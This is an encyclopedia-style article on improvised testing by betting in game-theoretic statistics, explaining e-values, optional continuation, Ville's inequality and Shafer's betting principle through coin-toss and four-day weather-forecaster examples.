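# Improvised testing in sequential experiments: choosing each next test after seeing earlier outcomes

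## The problem of continuing a study, and the betting game that addresses it

Improvised testing is a statistical method in which the tester bets against a hypothesis, or against a forecaster's probabilities, and chooses each bet after seeing how the earlier ones turned out. It comes from game-theoretic probability, Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's version of probability theory based on betting games. The tester's money measures the evidence. If she starts with 1 unit, puts in no more and ends with 30, she has given people good reason to doubt the odds she was betting at. Unlike conventional tests, improvised testing doesn't require a plan settled before the first observation, which matters because scientists often depart from their plans.

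*E-values as statistical evidence* (Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald, 2026) gives a typical case. Researchers try a new treatment on 50 patients, with a significance threshold of 0.05, and get a p-value of 0.1, which is "promising but not conclusive". Their boss likes the news and pays for another 30 patients. It would be wrong for the researchers to pool all 80 patients and recompute the p-value, or to put a separate p-value from each batch into a standard formula for combining them. Both methods assume that the researchers would have collected and combined both batches whatever the first one looked like, but they collected the second only because the first looked promising.

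The null hypothesis is the probability distribution (or set of distributions) under test; for a coin, it might be that heads has probability 1/2 on every toss, whatever came before. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed, and it depends on how the experiment was planned. Suppose eight tosses give two heads, a tail and then five heads. If the plan was to toss eight times and count heads, the p-value is the chance of seven or more heads, which is 9/256, or 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came up in a row, the p-value is the chance of that happening within eight tosses, which is 5/64, or 0.078. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) uses this example to show that a scientist who has only the data cannot tell which p-value is right. Neither is right if the person tossing the coin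 had no plan.

The same dependence affects error rates. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis. Someone who calls a coin unfair on seeing seven or more heads in eight tosses will be wrong about a fair coin 3.5% of the time, provided she stops at eight whatever the result. If she would have gone on tossing after a near miss, her error rate is no longer 3.5%.

Many researchers check their results before deciding whether to continue a study. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 56% of whom admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. It also quotes the researcher who led a well-known study of "power posing" and later disavowed its conclusion. Her team ran about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7,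 then 5, and checked the effect along the way. She recalled that at the time, "It seemed like saving money." Statisticians have complained about this practice since the 1940s, to little effect, and Ramdas and colleagues conclude that researchers need methods that accommodate it.

### Optional stopping and optional continuation

Optional stopping means ending a planned sequence of observations early, under a rule that depends on the data. For example, an experimenter might plan to toss a coin up to 100 times but quit if heads ever leads by 20. Optional continuation means deciding, after seeing data, whether and how to go on, possibly with an experiment nobody had planned. The boss's 30 extra patients are an example of optional continuation.

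The first term is older and dates from the debate over Joseph Rhine's card-guessing experiments. The second is recent. Shafer traces its first appearance in print to Allard Hendriksen's Leiden master's thesis, *Betting as an alternative to p-values* (2017), which applied it to combining the evidence of studies "done because of promising results of previous research on the same subject". Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, widened it to cover any deliberation, after looking at initial data, about whether and how to collect and analyze more. As of June 2023, the term had not appeared in any of the 34 statistics journals in the JSTOR archive.

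Writers classify decisions about continuing a study in different ways. Hendriksen counts any look at the data to decide whether to continue as optional stopping. Chugg and colleagues separate decisions within a single study from decisions to run another one. Shafer asks whether the tester adopted the rule at the outset, which is the distinction that matters for improvised testing. An extra toss is planned if a rule adopted at the outset called for it, even if that rule responds to the data, and improvised if the tester thought of it only after the experiment began.

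For a long time, statistical theory dealt only with planned experiments. Abraham Wald, who founded sequential analysis in the 1940s, studied schemes that specify in advance, for every possible sequence of outcomes, whether to stop and, if not, how to continue. George Barnard, reviewing Wald's book in 1947, saw it as bringing statistics into "the very process of experimentation itself". R. A. Fisher wrote in 1952 about experiments that each depend on what came before, but neither remark led to a theory of testing without a plan.

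### Forecaster, Skeptic and Reality

Game-theoretic probability starts from a game with three players. Each round has the same order of play:

1. Forecaster announces probabilities for the coming outcome.
2. Skeptic chooses a bet at those probabilities.
3. Reality announces the outcome, and the bet pays off.

The players see each other's moves. When Skeptic bets, she knows the current forecast and all earlier moves, but not the coming outcome. The rules don't limit what else anyone may know, and they allow collaboration. One person can even play both Forecaster and Skeptic, or both Forecaster and Reality. Most importantly, no player has to follow a strategy chosen beforehand. Skeptic may skip a round, change how she bets, or stop, without having planned to.

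To test a null hypothesis, the tester plays Skeptic. After each outcome, Forecaster announces the probabilities that the hypothesis assigns to the next one. In a clinical trial, the patients' results are Reality's moves. Shafer (2025), in *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, notes that in a randomized trial Forecaster can take his probabilities from the random assignment of treatments, while Skeptic can base bets on the statistician's hunches about which patients will benefit. The hunches may be as subjective as she likes, but if they are bad she will fail to make money.

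Reality moves last and sees the bet, but an example from Shafer shows that this puts Skeptic at little disadvantage. In each of 1,000 rounds, Forecaster gives a probability of heads, Skeptic bets, and Reality calls heads or tails. Skeptic begins with 1 euro and may never go below zero. She has a strategy which guarantees that either the share of heads ends up within 0.1 of Forecaster's average probability, or she finishes with at least 10 euros. The guarantee holds even if Forecaster and Reality conspire against her. This is a form of the law of large numbers, and it does not assume that Reality's calls are random.

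Skeptic's bets in a test take a particular form. A test variable is a nonnegative payoff whose expected value is 1 under the null hypothesis, given what she has already observed. For a fair coin, a ticket that pays 1.50 on heads and 0.50 on tails qualifies, since ½ × 1.50 + ½ × 0.50 = 1. The ticket costs 1, so under the null hypothesis the price is fair. Because the payoff is never negative, Skeptic can lose her stake but cannot end up in debt. (If the null hypothesis contains several distributions, statisticians call it composite, and the expected payoff must then be no more than 1 under each of them.)

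Skeptic starts with 1 and adds no money later. Her capital is what she holds after each round. If she buys the ticket above and the coin lands heads, her capital is 1.50. If she then puts all of it into the same kind of ticket and the coin lands heads again, her capital is 2.25. Her betting score is her final capital divided by her initial capital, and much of the statistical literature calls it an e-value. If she had put all her capital into this kind of ticket on each of the eight tosses described earlier, which gave seven heads and one tail, she would have finished with 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5. If she had started with 20 euros, she would have finished with about 171 euros, and her betting score would still be about 8.5.

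The 8.5 is the same whether the coin-tosser planned to toss eight times, planned to wait for five heads in a row or had no plan, because the calculation uses only the tosses that took place. But the calculation needs every toss. Ramdas and Wang point out that if somebody has dropped a few early tails without saying so, or reported only the best of several batches, no method that uses only the reported data can correct for this.

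### Two principles for discrediting probabilities

Treating the product of the payoffs as evidence requires a principle beyond the arithmetic of multiplying them. Any other statistical test also requires a further principle, because the mathematics of probability does not include a rule for when to stop believing a probability.

The traditional answer is Cournot's principle, named after the French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. It says that an event of small probability, named in advance, discredits the distribution if it happens. The smaller the probability, the greater the discredit. A tester who doubts that a coin is fair might name the event that the first five tosses all land heads, which has probability 1/32 for a fair coin, and count it as evidence against fairness if it happens. Naming the event in advance answers the common objection that something improbable always happens.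 Every particular sequence of eight tosses of a fair coin, for example, has probability 1/256.

Shafer's alternative, which he calls the fundamental principle for testing by betting, is that successive bets against a forecaster discredit the forecaster "to the extent that the final capital is large", provided that they "begin with unit capital and never risk more". Only the ratio of final to initial capital matters, so starting with one unit is just a convenience. Each bet may use only the money left over from the bets before it, so a Skeptic who has lost everything cannot borrow and try again. The principle does not require a strategy for the later rounds.

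Cournot's principle is the special case in which Skeptic makes a single all-or-nothing bet. Suppose the event she names has probability α, and she stakes her whole unit on it at Forecaster's odds. She receives 1/α if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The expected payoff is α × (1/α) + (1 − α) × 0 = 1, so this is a test variable. If the event happens, her betting score is 1/α, which is large exactly when α is small, so the forecaster is discredited to the same degree under both principles. For the five heads in a row, the score is 32. Betting also requires her to name the event in advance, because nobody can place a bet after the outcome is known.

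A conventional test at the 5% level is a bet of this kind. It pays 20 times the stake if the test rejects the null hypothesis and 0 otherwise. The researchers with the p-value of 0.1 staked everything on an event of probability 0.05, and it did not happen, so their capital is 0. They have nothing to bet on the 30 new patients, however encouraging the first 50 looked, and under the principle they cannot add new money. A test variable with graded payoffs could have left them some capital to continue with.

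Shafer rests his principle on the everyday judgment that a person who keeps losing money betting on a subject is not much of an expert in it, and he says explicitly that the principle is not a theorem. This basis seems about as secure as any that Cournot's principle has had, and it is easier to explain. The principle doesn't specify how high a score must be to count as large. By one convention that Shafer mentions, 4 is serious evidence and 10 is strong, which would put the 8.5 from the eight tosses between the two.

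### Where the ideas came from

In his 1939 thesis, Jean Ville studied the capital of bettors who start with 1 and never fall below 0. Ramdas and Wang recount that his target was a flaw in Richard von Mises's theory of probability and that he had no interest in helping scientists test hypotheses. In the 1980s and early 1990s, Philip Dawid developed what he called the prequential approach, arguing that statistical tests need not depend on probabilities for what might have happened but did not. His work partly inspired the game that Shafer and Vovk set out in their books of 2001 and 2019. A 2010 article by Dawid, Shafer, Vovk and three others, in the Rutgers–Royal Holloway research group's *Working Papers*, already lets Skeptic bet freely, with no strategy specified beforehand.

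Few statisticians worked on the subject before general methods for composite null hypotheses appeared around 2017. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2019) gave optional continuation as its main motivation, and credited Levin in 1976 and Zhang and colleagues in 2011 with independently inventing the central quantity. By then, several groups were publishing much the same idea under different names. On a video call in 2020, Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang agreed to call it the e-value. Shafer still prefers "betting score", which makes the betting interpretation explicit.

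## Running an improvised test, round by round

Shafer states the procedure for improvised testing as the fifth of seven principles for statistical testing. Principle 5 applies to a null hypothesis that gives probabilities for a series of outcomes X₁, X₂ and so on, which the tester observes one at a time. She sets her capital at s₀ = 1 and specifies a test variable S₁ for the first outcome. Then, starting with round t = 1:

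1. She observes the outcome xₜ.
2. She multiplies her capital by what the test variable pays on that outcome, so that sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × Sₜ(xₜ).
3. She specifies a test variable Sₜ₊₁ for the next outcome and returns to step 1.

She may stop after step 2 of any round, when she has settled one bet but not yet placed the next. In every round until she stops, sₜ measures the current evidence against the null hypothesis.

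The test variable in step 3 must have an expected value of 1 given the outcomes so far. Conditioning on earlier outcomes makes no difference for a fair coin, because the probabilities are the same on every toss, but it does for cards drawn from a shuffled deck. A ticket that pays 2 on a red card and 0 on a black one has an expected value of 1 on the first draw. If the first card is black, 26 of the remaining 51 cards are red, and the same ticket has an expected value of 52/51, so Skeptic may not use it on the second draw.

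Shafer's Principle 4 covers the planned version, in which the tester specifies a test martingale in advance. This requires a complete betting strategy, with a bet for every possible sequence of earlier outcomes. For four yes-or-no outcomes, it contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 bets, and for twenty it contains more than a million, though in practice a formula generates them. An improviser facing four outcomes makes four bets and never has to consider the other eleven.

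Shafer (2026), in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, writes that a researcher who searched opportunistically for significance can only guess what she would have done if the first test had come out differently. A researcher who improvises fair bets doesn't need to know this. Her capital still counts as evidence because no fair bet, whatever prompted it, raises her expected capital under the null hypothesis.

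### What to fix before each outcome, and what to leave open

Before each outcome, Skeptic must decide what she will observe and how she will measure it, which probabilities she is betting against, and what her bet pays on every possible outcome. If she wants to stake only part of her capital, she must also decide what fraction to stake.

Shafer (2020), in *Testing by betting*, specifies the timing more exactly: the tester must declare her bet before the outcome is revealed, and "in the situation in which you asserted P", where P is the probability distribution under test. Suppose that on Monday evening a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain for Tuesday, and early on Tuesday a radar image shows clear skies for hundreds of kilometres. A tester who then bets at Monday's odds is still betting before the outcome, but she is using information the forecaster didn't have. Her winning would be little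 evidence of how well he forecasts.

The bets are imaginary, as Shafer explains in *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, and the forecaster may be a person, a theory or an artificial intelligence. To place a bet, the bettor just writes it down where they can't alter it later.

Nothing about later rounds has to be decided in advance, not even how many there will be. Ramdas and Wang prove a version of this for one scientist who takes over from another. The second scientist can wait until the first has stopped before designing her bets, and the decision to switch can rest on personal judgment about the data. There can be any number of such handovers. Skeptic also doesn't need a theory of her own, or even to believe that some probability distribution describes the phenomenon correctly.

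### Four days against a weather forecaster

Shafer gives the example of a weather forecaster who decides each day, on a whim, what to forecast, such as the amount of rain or the temperature at 10 a.m. A doubter starts with $1 and bets against him every day, never risking more than she has accumulated. If she has $1,000 after a year or two, Shafer would consider that convincing evidence against the forecaster.

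In an invented example, Skeptic tests a forecaster over four days. The forecaster has no probability distribution for the four days as a whole, so the probabilities he announces each morning replace those a null hypothesis would supply. Skeptic forms her own probability for the same event and sets the payoff for each outcome by dividing her probability for it by his, which is one good rule among many.

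**Day 1.** Forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.7. Skeptic didn't know until now that the forecast would be about rain, so she could not have prepared a bet. The clouds look thin to her, so she puts the chance of rain at 0.5. Her bet pays 0.5/0.7, or 0.714, if it rains and 0.5/0.3, or 1.667, if it stays dry. It stays dry, and her capital rises from 1 to 1.67.

**Day 2.** Forecaster now gives a probability of 0.2 that the day will be warm (at least 20°C at 10 a.m.), so a strategy for betting on rain would be useless. Skeptic notices a southerly wind and thinks 0.4 is more accurate, so her bet pays 2 per unit staked if the day is warm and 0.75 if it isn't. She stakes all of her 1.67. The day is warm, so she now has 3.33.

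**Day 3.** The forecast is rain again, with probability 0.9. Skeptic also expects rain, but after the first day she suspects that Forecaster exaggerates, so she puts the probability at 0.6. Her bet multiplies her capital by 0.667 if it rains and by 4 if it stays dry. She gains if it stays dry, even though she considers that less likely, because she thinks Forecaster has given it too low a probability. It rains, and she loses a third of her capital, which falls to 2.22.

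**Day 4.** Forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8. Skeptic had thought she would probably lose on day 3, so the loss hasn't changed her opinion of Forecaster. She puts the chance of rain at 0.5, and her bet pays 0.625 if it rains and 2.5 if it stays dry. It stays dry, and she finishes with 5.56.

Each of the four bets has an expected value of 1 under the forecast in force when she made it:

| Day | Forecast | Expected payoff under the forecast | Outcome | Capital |
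|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.714 + 0.3 × 1.667 = 1 | dry | 1.67 |
| 2 | warm 0.2 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 1 | warm | 3.33 |
| 3 | rain 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.667 + 0.1 × 4 = 1 | rain | 2.22 |
| 4 | rain 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1 | dry | 5.56 |

Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. On that scale, Skeptic has a good reason to keep betting against this forecaster, but she is far from refuting him.

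We can also get the 5.56 by comparing the probabilities that Skeptic and Forecaster gave to the four outcomes that occurred. Skeptic's were 0.5, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.06. Forecaster's were 0.3, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.0108. The first product is 5.56 times the second. Skeptic's probabilities do not amount to a rival theory of the week's weather, because she never said what she would have thought on the second day if it had rained on the first. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) makes this point about two research teams, the second of which bets after seeing the first team's result. Together their bets give probabilities for the second outcome only given the first outcome that actually occurred.

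Statisticians have also run betting tests on real weather forecasts. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, compared competing forecasts of precipitation using e-values, which let the user stop the evaluation at any time. Their conclusions agreed with those of the best existing tests. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) uses e-values to test calibration, for example whether it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 0.7. Both papers give general methods for constructing the bets, whereas the Skeptic in the example relies on her own judgment each morning.

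### Holding back part of the capital

Skeptic staked all her capital each day, but she could still have limited her risk by choosing a ticket with milder payoffs. Suppose that on the third day she had bet only half of her 3.33 and kept the rest. For each unit of her total capital, she would then have had 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.833 after rain and 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 after a dry day. These payoffs are never negative, and their expected value under the forecast is again 0.9 × 0.833 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1, so they also form a test variable. Betting half her capital on the original ticket is therefore the same as betting all of it on a ticket with these payoffs.

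The same holds if she stakes any share λ of her capital on a test variable S and keeps the rest. Each unit of capital then turns into (1 − λ) + λS, which can't be negative and has expected value (1 − λ) + λ × 1 = 1. When λ is 0, she sits the round out and her capital doesn't change.

Staking only a share λ of her money has the same effect as moving Skeptic's probabilities a fraction 1 − λ of the way towards the forecast. The milder ticket for the third day, for example, is the one she would have bought if she had put the chance of rain at 0.75, halfway between her 0.6 and Forecaster's 0.9. It pays 0.75/0.9 = 0.833 if it rains and 0.25/0.1 = 2.5 if it doesn't. With this ticket, she would have had 2.78 after the rain instead of 2.22.

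Shafer also considers the opposite case, in which Skeptic buys a payoff that costs more than she has. On the first day her ticket paid at least 0.714 whatever the weather, so somebody might safely have lent her 1 unit to buy a second one. The two tickets together pay 1.43 if it rains and 3.33 if it stays dry. After repaying the loan, she has 0.43 or 2.33. The expected value is 0.7 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 2.33 = 1, so she has bought a riskier test variable with her own 1 unit. This doesn't break the rule against raising new capital, because the tickets cover the loan in either case. Any bet that cannot take her below zero is a nonnegative payoff whose expected value equals her current capital, so it can be described as staking all her capital on a test variable.

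Skeptic may want to hold back some of her capital, because if she stakes it all, a single payoff of 0 ends her test, as it did for the researchers with the p-value of 0.1. Ramdas and Wang suggest that scientists who pool their results could agree to replace each test variable S by (1 + S)/2, so that no single batch of data can destroy more than half of the existing evidence. Skeptic has to choose the fraction she stakes before she sees the outcome. Otherwise she could claim to have staked everything when she won and almost nothing when she lost.

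### A record of each round

A written record lets Skeptic show that she followed the procedure. For the third day, it might look like this:

| Entry | Day 3 | Written |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to observe | at least 1 mm of rain in the airport gauge, 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. | before |
| Forecast | rain 0.9, dry 0.1 | before |
| Capital before | 3.33 | before |
| Payoff per unit | rain 2/3, dry 4 | before |
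| Time of the bet | 7:40 a.m. | before |
| Outcome | rain | after |
| Capital after | 3.33 × 2/3 = 2.22 | after |

The record must include the payoffs for both outcomes, including the one that didn't happen. If Skeptic had written only that the bet paid 4 on a dry day, nobody could tell whether it would have paid 2/3 on a rainy day, which would make the bet fair, or 1, which would make its expected value 1.3. The record must also include every day she bet. If she left out the third day, her final capital would appear to be 8.33.

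Rounding a payoff up can push the expected value slightly over the limit. For example, writing the payoff for rain as 0.667 gives an expected value of 1.0003, and such excesses multiply over many rounds. Using fractions or rounding payoffs down avoids this.

Skeptic's reasons for a bet don't enter the calculation, so a minimal record can omit them. A brief note of them may still be useful, because Shafer thinks that the degree of discredit depends partly on the players' reputation, and that cautious betting based on expertise persuades people more than careless betting based on magical thinking.

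Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, describe a round of yes-or-no forecasting more compactly. They list, in order, any background information, the forecast p, Skeptic's stake s, the outcome y (1 if the event happens and 0 if not) and her new capital, which is her old capital plus s × (y − p). The stake is the number of tickets she buys at price p, each paying 1 if the event happens. A negative stake means she sells tickets. On the third day, Skeptic's bet was equivalent to selling 11.11 tickets on rain at 0.90 each. It rained, so she paid out 1 on each, losing a net 0.10 per ticket and 1.11 in all, and her capital fell from 3.33 to 2.22.

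In this form, a single number describes the bet, and every stake is automatically fair under the forecast. Skeptic still has to check that her capital can't go below zero. With 3.33 in hand, she could have sold at most 33.3 tickets.

When the forecast covers more than two outcomes, Skeptic has to write down a payoff for each one instead of a single number. Suppose Forecaster gives probabilities of 0.5 for no rain, 0.3 for light rain and 0.2 for heavy rain. If Skeptic thinks he is underrating the chance of heavy rain, she might choose payoffs of 0.6, 1 and 2. The check is the same as before: 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.

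## Why the capital counts as evidence when there was no plan

Anyone can check that each of Skeptic's bets was fair when she made it, but that alone doesn't show that her final capital measures the evidence. If she follows a complete betting strategy, probability theory provides most of the remaining argument, because it limits how likely she is to get rich by luck. If she improvises, she has no such strategy, so the theorems don't directly apply, and statisticians disagree about how to justify the claim without them.

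### Fair bets leave the expected capital at 1

Suppose first that Skeptic does have a complete strategy. Let Mₜ be her capital after round t, with M₀ = 1. In each round she puts all of it into a test variable Sₜ. (Staking only part of it amounts to choosing a milder test variable.) She already knows Mₜ₋₁ when she bets, so under the null hypothesis her expected capital after the next outcome is

E(Mₜ | earlier outcomes) = Mₜ₋₁ × E(Sₜ | earlier outcomes) = Mₜ₋₁ × 1 = Mₜ₋₁.

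Averaging over all possible earlier outcomes gives E(Mₜ) = E(Mₜ₋₁). The same holds for every earlier round, so E(Mₜ) = M₀ = 1.

Each bet may depend in any way on earlier outcomes, and the rounds don't have to be independent. Suppose Skeptic starts with 1 and tests a fair coin with a ticket that pays 1.50 on heads and 0.50 on tails. After heads she stakes all 1.50 on a bolder ticket, which pays 1.80 per unit staked on heads and 0.20 on tails. After tails she skips the second toss. She finishes with 2.70 after two heads, 0.30 after heads and then tails, and 0.50 after either sequence that starts with tails. The four sequences are equally likely, so her average final capital is (2.70 + 0.30 + 0.50 + 0.50)/4 = 1, the amount she started with.

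### The chance of getting rich by luck

Skeptic's capital is never negative, so an expected value of 1 limits how often it can be large. Let p be the probability that she has at least 20 after some fixed number of rounds. Those cases contribute at least 20p to her expected capital, and the other cases can't reduce it. Her expected capital is 1, so p is at most 1/20. In general, the probability that her capital is at least 1/α is at most α, which is Markov's inequality.

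The same bound holds if Skeptic stops at a time that depends on the data, as long as her rule for stopping uses only what she has seen so far. Probabilists call such a time a stopping time. Stopping is equivalent to buying, in every later round, a ticket that pays 1 whatever happens. That ticket is a fair bet that leaves her capital unchanged, so her capital after n rounds still has an expected value of 1. If she always stops by round n, this is her final capital, and Markov's inequality gives the bound.

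If the test has no last round, the expected final capital can be less than 1 but not more. Suppose Skeptic bets everything on heads at every toss of a fair coin and stops at the first tails. After n tosses she has 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ and otherwise nothing, so her expected capital is still 1. But with probability 1 tails eventually comes up and she finishes with nothing, so her expected final capital is 0.

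By Ville's inequality, the probability that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To prove this, suppose she stops betting as soon as she has at least 1/α. If she reaches this target by round n, she still has at least 1/α at round n, and by Markov's inequality the probability of that is at most α. This is true for every n. As n grows, the probability that she has reached the target by round n rises towards the probability that she ever reaches it, which therefore can't exceed α either.

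According to Ramdas and colleagues, Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin because a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning everything the casino owns. The bound is often close to the true probability. Suppose a Skeptic puts all her money into the 1.50/0.50 ticket on every toss of a fair coin. If she ever reaches 20, her last win multiplied a capital below 20 by 1.5, so she then has between 20 and 30. If she never reaches 20, her capital shrinks toward 0. Her expected capital of 1 therefore equals the chance of reaching 20 times the average amount she has when she does, so that chance is between 3.3% and 5%.

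Conventional p-values have no such protection. A researcher who recomputes one after every observation and continues long enough will eventually get a value below 0.05, even if the null hypothesis is true. The statistician Francis Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion" in 1954.

Ville's inequality also covers unplanned stopping. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that Skeptic's capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, so the chance that she stops with 20 or more is also at most 5%. This holds whether she follows a stopping rule, loses interest or runs out of funding.

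### The bets nobody wrote down

Unplanned betting is harder to justify. In the two-toss example, the average of 1 includes what Skeptic would have held after tails. If an improviser sees heads on the first toss, chooses the bolder ticket for the second, and never considers what she would have done after tails, two of the four numbers in that average are missing. She therefore has no expected final capital, and her method has no definite probability of reaching 20 or any other target. In the four-day weather test, the forecasts that would have followed different weather are missing too.

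Even without a plan, each bet the tester made had an expected payoff of 1 when she made it. Statisticians have argued in three ways that this is enough for her capital to count as evidence. One approach assigns probabilities to her decisions, another fills in the missing bets, and the third treats success at betting as evidence without deriving this from a theorem.

### Giving the tester's decisions probabilities

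Imagine a probability model that covers the outcomes and also everything that influences the tester, such as her hunches, her budget and her conversations with colleagues. Let Fₜ₋₁ stand for all of this information up to the moment she places her bet on outcome Xₜ. Her test variable Sₜ is now random, but Fₜ₋₁ determines it. The argument needs one condition: Fₜ₋₁ must contain no information about the next outcome beyond what the forecast already used. In other words, P(Xₜ = x | Fₜ₋₁) must equal the forecast probability of x. Then

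E(Sₜ(Xₜ) | Fₜ₋₁) = Σₓ Sₜ(x) × P(Xₜ = x | Fₜ₋₁) = 1,

and the earlier proofs go through with Fₜ₋₁ in place of the earlier outcomes. Vovk (2024), in *The diachronic Bayesian*, a paper on testing forecasts that change over time, shows in this way that Skeptic's capital is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value.

Most influences on a tester satisfy the condition. She can choose her bets by rolling dice, or become bolder because her boss was pleased, and neither affects the next toss of a coin. But a tip about the toss can violate the condition. Suppose a colleague can partly see how a fair coin is about to land and names the right side 60% of the time. Skeptic buys tickets that pay 1.20 if the coin lands on the side her colleague names and 0.80 if it doesn't. Each ticket is fair if both sides have probability 1/2, but given the tip its expected payoff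 is 0.6 × 1.20 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 1.04. If the colleague is right 120 times in 200 tosses, Skeptic finishes with about 56, even though the coin is fair.

The tester doesn't need to know the probabilities of her own decisions, because the calculation uses only the probabilities of the next outcome. But the model has to exist in some sense, and it's hard to say what it would contain. Vovk notes that a serious weather forecaster receives data from stations all over the world, and says the total information is in many cases "an unmanageable notion that is even difficult to imagine".

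Vovk proves that any series of outcomes can be combined with any series of forecasts in a finite probability model, as long as the forecasts never give a possible sequence probability 0. The model gives that combination a positive probability and makes every forecast the correct one given the information at the time. So forecasts that look erratic can always be the result of hidden information.

Shafer objects that nobody holds such a model, though he doesn't deny that one is possible. To write down a joint distribution for an improvised series of experiments, someone would have to know in advance how likely the researchers were to think of each new experiment. He calls this imaginary person a demigod and writes, "I am not tempted by this fantasy". The objection is strongest as a point about communication. A scientist who explains her evidence by appealing to unknown probabilities for her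 own future ideas will probably lose her audience, even if the mathematics is sound.

### Filling in the missing bets

We can also fill in the improviser's missing bets afterwards. The tester in the earlier example bought the 1.50/0.50 ticket, saw heads, and then chose the bolder ticket. The table shows her final capital under three versions of what she might have done after tails.

| Tosses | Sits out after tails | Repeats the first ticket | Bets everything on tails |
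|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 2.70 | 2.70 | 2.70 |
| heads, tails | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| tails, heads | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |
| tails, tails | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every version is a complete strategy with an expected capital of 1, and all of them give her the same capital after the tosses that took place. The same construction works for a test of any length. For each situation the improviser never faced, we can fill in any fair bet, or no bet. The result is a test martingale that matches her actual capital at every step, so Ville's inequality applies to it. She can therefore say that her chance of ever reaching 20 under the null hypothesis was at most 5%, without knowing what she would have done in the other cases, as long as it would have been fair.

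Designers of clinical trials use similar reasoning. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (Brannath and Fischer, 2026) describes trials with a planned first stage and a second stage that the researchers design after seeing the first-stage data. Before the trial, the researchers fix a conditional error function A, which specifies for each possible first-stage result how much type I error probability remains for the second stage. Under the null hypothesis, the average of A must be at most α. After the first stage, the researchers may choose any second-stage test that rejects a true null hypothesis with probability at most the value of A for the observed result. The overall probability of a false rejection is then at most the average of A, and so at most α. The researchers can leave the second-stage test "completely unspecified for all interim data except the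 actually observed ones".

However, the capital doesn't count as evidence just because some test martingale matches it on the path taken. Suppose a cheat waits for each toss and then writes down a ticket that pays 2 on the side that came up. After two heads he has 4, the same as someone who bet everything on heads twice, and after two tails he has 4, the same as someone who bet everything on tails twice. For each sequence, some legitimate strategy would have produced his capital, but no single strategy fits all four sequences, because its average capital would be 4 instead of 1. The honest improviser's bets are part of one strategy because she writes down both payoffs of each ticket before she knows which one she will get.

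The argument also assumes that she would have bet fairly in the cases that never arose. Suppose, if the first toss had been tails, she would have quietly ignored her loss, started again with a new unit and skipped the second toss. Her average final capital would then have been (2.70 + 0.30 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.25. We can still fill in her missing bets with fair ones, but they no longer describe what she would have done, and her actual habits may have an error rate above α.

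### Shafer's answer

For Shafer, the tester's capital of 2.70 still counts in full as evidence, because she did not raise new money. This follows directly from his principle for testing by betting, which doesn't require assigning probabilities to her decisions or specifying what she would have done after tails.

A conventional statistician starts from Cournot's principle about events of small probability, then uses Markov's inequality to show that a large payoff is improbable and so counts as evidence against the hypothesis. Shafer proposes starting from the large payoff instead. He argues that this is easier for the public to understand and that it puts the right burden on anyone who offers a failed test as support for the hypothesis. That person must claim that she bet so well, with so much data, that nobody else is likely to succeed.

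A betting score can therefore exist where, strictly speaking, an e-value can't. An e-value is the observed value of a random variable that someone could in principle have written down beforehand. Suppose one scientist turns 1 unit of capital into 3 with her experiment, and a second scientist then thinks of a new experiment and multiplies the 3 by 4. Their joint score is 12, although no single bet with a payoff of 12 was ever offered.

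In *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, Shafer also tries to justify improvised testing from Cournot's principle without mentioning bets. He has to add three new principles in turn, to permit graded payoffs, then test martingales chosen in advance, and then improvisation. He finds that each makes sense as a special case of the betting principle, and says he knows no other way to motivate the one for test martingales. This shows that a statistician who wants to improvise without the betting principle must adopt something just as substantial, though it doesn't prove that the betting principle is correct.

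The principle doesn't, however, include an error rate. Shafer interprets a score of 20 on the same scale as the occurrence of an event that had probability 1/20 and was named in advance, but for an improviser this is a convention about strength of evidence. It doesn't imply that people who test as she does will reach 20 against a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time. To claim that, she needs one of the arguments about strategies or probabilities.

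### What Ville's inequality licenses

Statisticians often cite Ville's inequality as the reason researchers may continue a study as they please. Shafer admits he has said so himself, and now calls it careless. One of his reasons is that "a theorem is never more than mathematics; it cannot authorize anything". The other is that the inequality assumes a test martingale chosen in advance, so it supports a tester who stops when she likes, but not one who changes her bets or her experiment along the way. As he reads it, the inequality at most lets her use 1 divided by the highest capital she has reached as a p-value.

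Ramdas and colleagues, who include Shafer, write that researchers can keep deciding whether to collect more data, "stopping whenever and for any reason whatsoever". Brannath and Fischer go further and let the tester choose each new bet using earlier data and even external information. They require each betting score to have an expected value of at most 1, given the earlier scores, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The product of the scores is then a nonnegative process whose expected value never rises. They conclude from Ville's inequality that a tester who rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α has a type I error probability of at most α.

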